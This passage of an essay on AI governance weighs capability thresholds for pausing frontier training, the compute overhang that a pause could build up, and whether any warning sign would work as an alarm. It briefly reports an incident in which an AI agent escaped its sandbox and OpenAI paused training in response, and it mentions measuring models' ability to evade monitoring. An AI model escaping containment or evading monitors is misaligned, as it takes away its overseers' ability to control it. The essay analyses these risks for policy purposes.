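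Kaplan would combine several measures, such as general ability, ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, with evaluators inside the companies. Pachocki's proposal also allows for "other measurements", so the two are closer than they seem. Kaplan's case against using loss alone is convincing because OpenAI's own models differ so much in ability at nearly the same loss. Publishing losses is still useful, since a sudden fall would give outsiders a reason to ask what had changed.

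Neither proposal covers a method that doesn't learn by predicting text, such as Byrnes's. OpenAI also hasn't worked out enforcement. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, endorsed the idea of limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that agreement among all the leading developers will be especially hard to reach.

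### Pausing while chips accumulate

A limit that stops training while factories keep making chips can create an overhang of surplus computing power. Altman raised this concern in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which favoured an early arrival with a slow takeoff, partly because less of this surplus would have built up by then. Hanson used the same reasoning in 1994 to argue against delaying brain emulation.

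Suppose governments stop companies from training new frontier models for two years. The world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, and researchers working with small models make algorithms three times as efficient each year. When the pause ends, a developer with the same share of the world's chips can increase the effective compute of its next training run by a factor of

$$2.6^2 \times 3^2 \approx 61$$

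Without the pause, twelvefold annual growth would have produced a 144-fold increase over the same two years, spread over several models. So the developer is behind by only about four months plus the time it takes to train the new model. Safety teams get two quiet years but then face one large jump instead of several smaller ones.

*Superintelligence 27*, the same reading group's notes on a later chapter of Bostrom's book, lists other drawbacks he saw in a large hardware overhang. It would be harder to limit how much hardware an AI could access, and small projects, which are less likely to care about safety, would have a better chance of success.

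Governments could also limit chip production. If the stock of chips stayed constant, the jump in the example would fall from 61-fold to ninefold. In 2010, Sandberg considered deliberately slowing hardware progress but asked who would want to. A freeze is more practical now that AI depends on so few suppliers. It would still require cooperation from several countries, and algorithms would continue to improve.

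Demand for chips would also fall, because investors would be less willing to pay for chips that developers couldn't use for training. Some demand would remain because customers would keep using existing models during a pause, and OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power to serve customers in 2025. If capacity grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold, the jump after two years would be about 20-fold. But companies would keep receiving chips they had already ordered, so a short pause would reduce the supply less than a long one.

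Governments could also end the pause in stages. If each training run could use at most three times the effective compute of the one before, developers would need four runs to use up a 61-fold surplus, and safety teams could test each model before the next run began. Enforcing that limit would take the same authority that enforced the pause. Altman's objection is therefore strongest against a pause that collapses suddenly, for example because one country leaves the agreement.

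OpenAI may have gone through something similar by accident. In a LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026. In gw's account, OpenAI could then apply two years of research at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw estimates that the resulting burst of progress took five to six months. gw isn't certain of this account, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

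If gw is right, the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss was partly catching up, and it should slow once the surplus runs out. The example supports Altman's concern about overhangs. It also supports Kaplan's, because OpenAI's models kept improving through reinforcement learning while pretraining was stuck.

### Whether any sign would count as an alarm

More warning is useful only if people act on it. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign of AGI would persuade them to act the way a fire alarm does. An alarm both announces a fire and lets everyone know at the same moment that leaving is acceptable, so nobody worries about looking foolish.

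Yudkowsky cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

Yudkowsky argued that AI has no equivalent of a fire alarm because experts don't agree beforehand on which achievement would show that human-level AI is close, so people can explain away each new achievement. Even the inventors may not know how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later.

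Events since then contradict part of this argument, because people can now worry about AI in public without looking foolish. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In September 2026, according to Constantin, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI.

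Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about collective action. The leading companies kept training after the 2023 letter, and the White House accord of 2026 is voluntary. People also still dispute what each sign means. METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to help from AI. But the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, asks why it couldn't be caused by training models to reason, which had sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024 and might have reached Anthropic later. If so, the doubling would be a one-time change and much less alarming.

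If the last missing ingredient is an idea, outsiders might have at most 14 months of warning, so they couldn't wait for the kind of evidence that established an earlier speed-up in AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024, but its data run to at least November 2025, 19 months later.

Specific incidents have produced faster responses. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running it safely. The failure was obvious without any trend analysis. But only one company paused, and the first serious incident with a much more capable system might do too much damage to serve as a warning.

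Developers and governments could try to create an alarm by choosing a warning sign and a response in advance, as Pachocki proposes, but it is hard to know where to set the level. When OpenAI published its losses, Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 might therefore come too late, or it might stop training long before there was any danger. Because stopping a frontier training run is expensive, companies would probably press for a looser limit after one or two false alarms.
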